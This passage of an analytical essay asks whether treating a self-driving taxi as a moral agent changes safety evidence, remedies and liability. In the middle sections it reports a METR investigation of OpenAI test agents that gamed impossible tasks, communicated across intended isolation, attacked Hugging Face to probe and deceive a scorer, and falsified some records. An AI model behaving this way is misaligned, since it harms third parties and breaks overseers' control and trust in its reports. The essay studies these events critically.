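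Floridi and Sanders's rule also deals badly with chance, because a single breach makes the agent evil. The developer's criterion was fewer than one injury of this kind in 10 million miles. Its 500 taxis drove about 525,000 miles in the week between the update and the collision. If the function is the injury rate so far, it jumped from zero to about 19 per 10 million miles when the taxi hit the cyclist, and the system became evil at that moment. But even a fleet with a true rate of exactly one in 10 million miles would have had about a 5% chance of injuring somebody that soon:

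1 − e^(−525,000 / 10,000,000) ≈ 0.051

The collision is a good reason to suspect the new version and take it off the road while somebody checks it, but it doesn't prove that the version fails its criterion. A 2026 SAE proposal on the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would likewise count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion.

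### When old evidence stops counting

Adaptability looks more useful to a safety engineer, since test results may no longer apply to a system that has changed its own rules, but existing regulations already cover software changes. UN Regulation 156 on software updates requires a manufacturer to check whether an update means that "test results no longer cover the vehicle", according to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site. The manufacturer must also record the update's purpose and the systems it may affect. The European Commission regulation provides for an identification number for the approved driving software, which makes it easier to tell when a car is running different software.

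It is harder to decide how big a change has to be before the developer must repeat its tests. In May 2026 the UN drafting group put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of topics for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Floridi and Sanders's test of adaptability doesn't help with this decision if the person applying it can see how the system works, as the developer can:

| What has changed | Is the system adaptable? | Do the old tests still apply? |
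|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| The developer has installed a new version | No | Only if somebody checks that they do |
| MENACE, the matchbox machine, has played 100 games | No | No |
| Cyclists have started to ride differently | No | Only if somebody checks that they do |

The last row matters because a safety case depends on the streets as well as the software. If cyclists learn that the taxis usually give way, they might pull out more boldly, and the simulated cyclists would then be out of date. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Two of its conclusions were that an assurance case should state its assumptions about both the system and its environment, and that engineers need to pay careful attention to new or changed functions.

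The resident who filmed the taxis for a year had a better way of noticing change, because she watched how closely they passed cyclists. A developer could also measure passing distances every week and re-examine its evidence whenever they shift, even if the version number is the same. Safety performance indicators already cover much of this. Floridi and Sanders's advice to state what an observer can see is therefore useful for safety evidence, and just as useful if nobody calls the taxi an agent.

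### Censure and recall

Companies can already patch, restrict or withdraw faulty software without judging it evil, so Floridi and Sanders's grades of censure give them no new remedy. In one example from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Agents" here has its computing sense of programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks. OpenAI said of the main model involved that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", according to readers who quoted the statement in an online discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

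Censure is in one respect a worse guide than ordinary engineering, because its most severe grade, deletion without a backup, would destroy evidence. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require a manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during testing before approval. If the driving system had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show that it had dealt with the cause. That is much harder if nobody can run the software again. Even OpenAI's milder restriction prevented outside investigators from questioning the main model. The taxi's developer should remove the faulty version from every car but keep a copy for investigators.

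A reader in the same discussion worried that such harsh treatment would teach future AIs not to get caught. If a system could learn what had happened to earlier ones and change its behaviour in response, anyone choosing a remedy would have to consider how the remedy would affect other systems, much as they do when punishing people. The taxi's software cannot do this, so for now its developer only has to consider which remedy makes the roads safer.

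### Explaining what a system is after

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing for agency by treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals and seeing whether this predicts its behaviour. He called this taking the "intentional stance". He counted anything whose behaviour can be usefully predicted this way as an intentional system. List regards successful prediction as good evidence of agency, but not as agency itself. Floridi and Sanders left goals out of their definition of agency, so any benefit from explaining behaviour by goals comes from a different definition.

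The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the benefit. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

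Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answers anyway. They could have stopped there if they only wanted the answers, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got them, and they kept looking for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI had not included a check on how the answers were obtained. The agents' behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal based on a false belief, which fits List's definition of an intentional agent.

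Engineers who examined the test system part by part could reasonably have asked whether the answers were secure and the agents properly isolated, but those questions would not have led them to expect that agents that already had the answers would keep attacking. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that relying only on more secure test environments was a "losing battle". More capable agents with the same motivations would try to get round the new barriers too.

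This changes what a safety case for such agents should contain. A claim that they cannot escape needs evidence about the barriers, and that evidence weakens with each more capable model. A claim that they will not try needs evidence about what they pursue, for example when they cannot complete a task honestly. Knowing what they pursue also suggests a remedy, which is to stop giving them impossible tasks. None of this depends on whether the agents are conscious or open to blame.

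METR's account of the agents' motives is uncertain. It relies heavily on their written reasoning, and at least 96 transcripts contained some falsified records, although the falsifications METR found were small tests. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which were often unreliable.

Driving software leaves no written reasoning of this kind, but engineers can still ask what its training has led it to pursue. Suppose training rewarded the taxi for making progress and penalised it for collisions. It might then have learned to squeeze past cyclists when the wait would be long. Engineers could test this by comparing how much room it leaves when the wait would be two seconds and when it would be thirty. If it leaves less room when the wait is longer, they should look for the same trade-off at crossings and bus stops. The test is useful, and engineers would not think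 of it from inspecting the sensors. But they could think of it just by asking what the training rewarded, so describing the system as having goals adds less for the taxi than for OpenAI's agents.

### Machines as parties to an investigation

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a way of investigating accidents in which machines and people give one another commands. Both are treated as "principals". Each principal signs its commands, and the system keeps a record that nobody can secretly alter. After an accident, the method identifies the commands whose effects contributed to the harm, then replays events without them. If removing one command would have prevented the harm, the principal that issued it gets a grade of 1. If either of two commands would have been enough to cause the harm, the principal behind each gets 1/2. The grades need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of the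 blame.

The method reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can show that a robot broke a rule without affecting the outcome. Du and Chen tested it on incidents modelled on real robot accidents, and it correctly recovered the responsibility they had built into them. They intend the results to inform human and legal judgement, not replace it.

In this method, a machine's duties are only the rules that somebody has registered for it, which would count as tasks in the York models. A principal that follows its rules is never found culpable, so the taxi's software would be cleared if nobody had written a rule about cyclists and parked vans. Investigators would still have to ask who should have written one. They would also need evidence from outside the record of commands, because that record might include the decision to overtake but not a manager's remark that the launch date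 could not move.

### A licence for moral machines

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, is fit to be held responsible. An operator would have to provide evidence of this to get a licence, and might also need assets or insurance to pay for any harm. List would impose a similar requirement on powerful companies. He wants to prevent people from escaping liability by saying "the algorithm did it".

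Calling the taxi an agent would change its safety case more than any other possible contribution. The developer would have to claim that the taxi meets List's three conditions: moral agency, knowledge and control. List thinks driverless cars need moral judgement because nobody can write instructions for every situation. His example is a car that must either hit a child or swerve and damage a parked vehicle's mirror.

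List does not say in detail what evidence would be enough, so the following tests are only suggestions. Reviewers could give the system unfamiliar situations and compare its verdicts with those of a varied group of people. They could then change a verdict inside the system to see whether its verdicts affect how the car drives. They could also give it one good objection and one irrelevant one, and check that only the good one changes what it does. List supports fitting an "ethical black box", which records sensor readings and internal data so that investigators can reconstruct a decision after an accident.

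Passing these tests would show that the system can do something useful, but Véliz could still deny that it acts for moral reasons. The OpenAI agents raise a more practical problem, because they guessed what would score well and tried to make their records look right. A machine that could pass a test of moral judgement might also be able to recognise the test and give the answers its examiners hoped for. The taxi's software is too simple to do this or to pass the test.

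As a fallback, List proposes transferring responsibility fully to the system's legal representatives. A regulator can check this much more easily, by reading the company's legal undertaking and its insurance policy. Britain's authorised self-driving entity already comes close to this arrangement. The transfer changes who has a duty and who pays, without requiring anyone to decide whether the car is an agent. Where responsible machines are unrealistic, List also suggests strict liability for the owners or operators, though he questions whether machines that can't be held responsible should make high-stakes decisions at all.

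One weakness of the proposal is that either the machine's fitness or the transfer of responsibility could satisfy it. A company that had proved its car was a responsible agent might argue that it need not accept full responsibility itself. List would still hold designers, owners and regulators responsible for their own parts, but a rule that always required the transfer and treated moral judgement as an extra safeguard would protect the cyclist better.

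### What the word can cost

Companies might use the word "agent" to shift blame to a machine, although experiments have not yet tested whether this works for a car's developer. An investigation can also shift attention from the company to its agents. METR's seven questions were mostly about the agents, including how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the analysis and limited the dates it covered, and that the company had not known its agents were carrying out the attack.

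Even a perfect account of the agents' motives would not explain why nobody at OpenAI noticed, because that is a question about the company. The investigation left that question out because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on the scope, not because of the word "agent". OpenAI also published its own report. But the case shows that people can learn a lot about what a machine was trying to do and still not know whether its makers took enough care.

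An injured person gains little from an agent that has no money. List cites a 2017 European Parliament report that recommended exploring a legal status for robots as "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Somebody would have to provide the money. If the developer gave the taxi $50,000 and the cyclist was owed $100,000, she would receive only half unless she could also claim from a company or an insurer. If she could claim the full amount from them, the taxi's legal status would not increase what she received. The taxi also could not justify the decision to release its software, because people made that decision.

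### The cyclist's case written twice

Suppose investigators find that the simulated cyclist pulled out in only 300 of the 30,000 encounters, and that the safety engineer knew this when he approved the update, after his managers had announced the release date. The table shows the safety case and the findings with and without the claim that the taxi is an agent, with every difference in bold. The version with the claim includes Floridi and Sanders's moral language and an explanation in terms of goals.

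| | Without the agency claim | With the agency claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | Within its domain, the new version injures fewer than one cyclist who pulls out per 10 million miles | Within its domain, the new version, **which is a moral agent to someone watching from the street**, injures fewer than one cyclist who pulls out per 10 million miles |
| Evidence | Track tests, simulations and reports of close passes | Track tests, simulations and reports of close passes, **plus a test of whether it leaves less room when waiting would take longer** |
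| Duty | The safety engineer must check that the evidence supports the claim | The safety engineer must check that the evidence supports the claim |
| Finding about the taxi | It wrongly predicted that she would stay near the kerb | It wrongly predicted that she would stay near the kerb **and is accountable, in Floridi's sense, for her injury** |
| Finding about people | The engineer knew that the tests were too narrow, and his managers had put pressure on him by announcing the date | The engineer knew that the tests were too narrow, and his managers had put pressure on him by announcing the date |
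| Remedy | Withdraw the version, keep a copy and improve the tests | Withdraw the version **as censure**, keep a copy and improve the tests |
| Who answers to the cyclist | The engineer, his managers and the company | The engineer, his managers and the company |

The extra test is the only difference that might have prevented the injury. The other words in bold would not change what anyone had to do. If the test had shown that the taxi left cyclists less room when waiting took longer, the engineer would have had another reason to delay the release. But he could have added that test to the version without the agency claim.

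Under List's proposal, the developer would also need to show that a company had accepted full responsibility, because the taxi makes no moral judgements. The cyclist would take her claim to that company.
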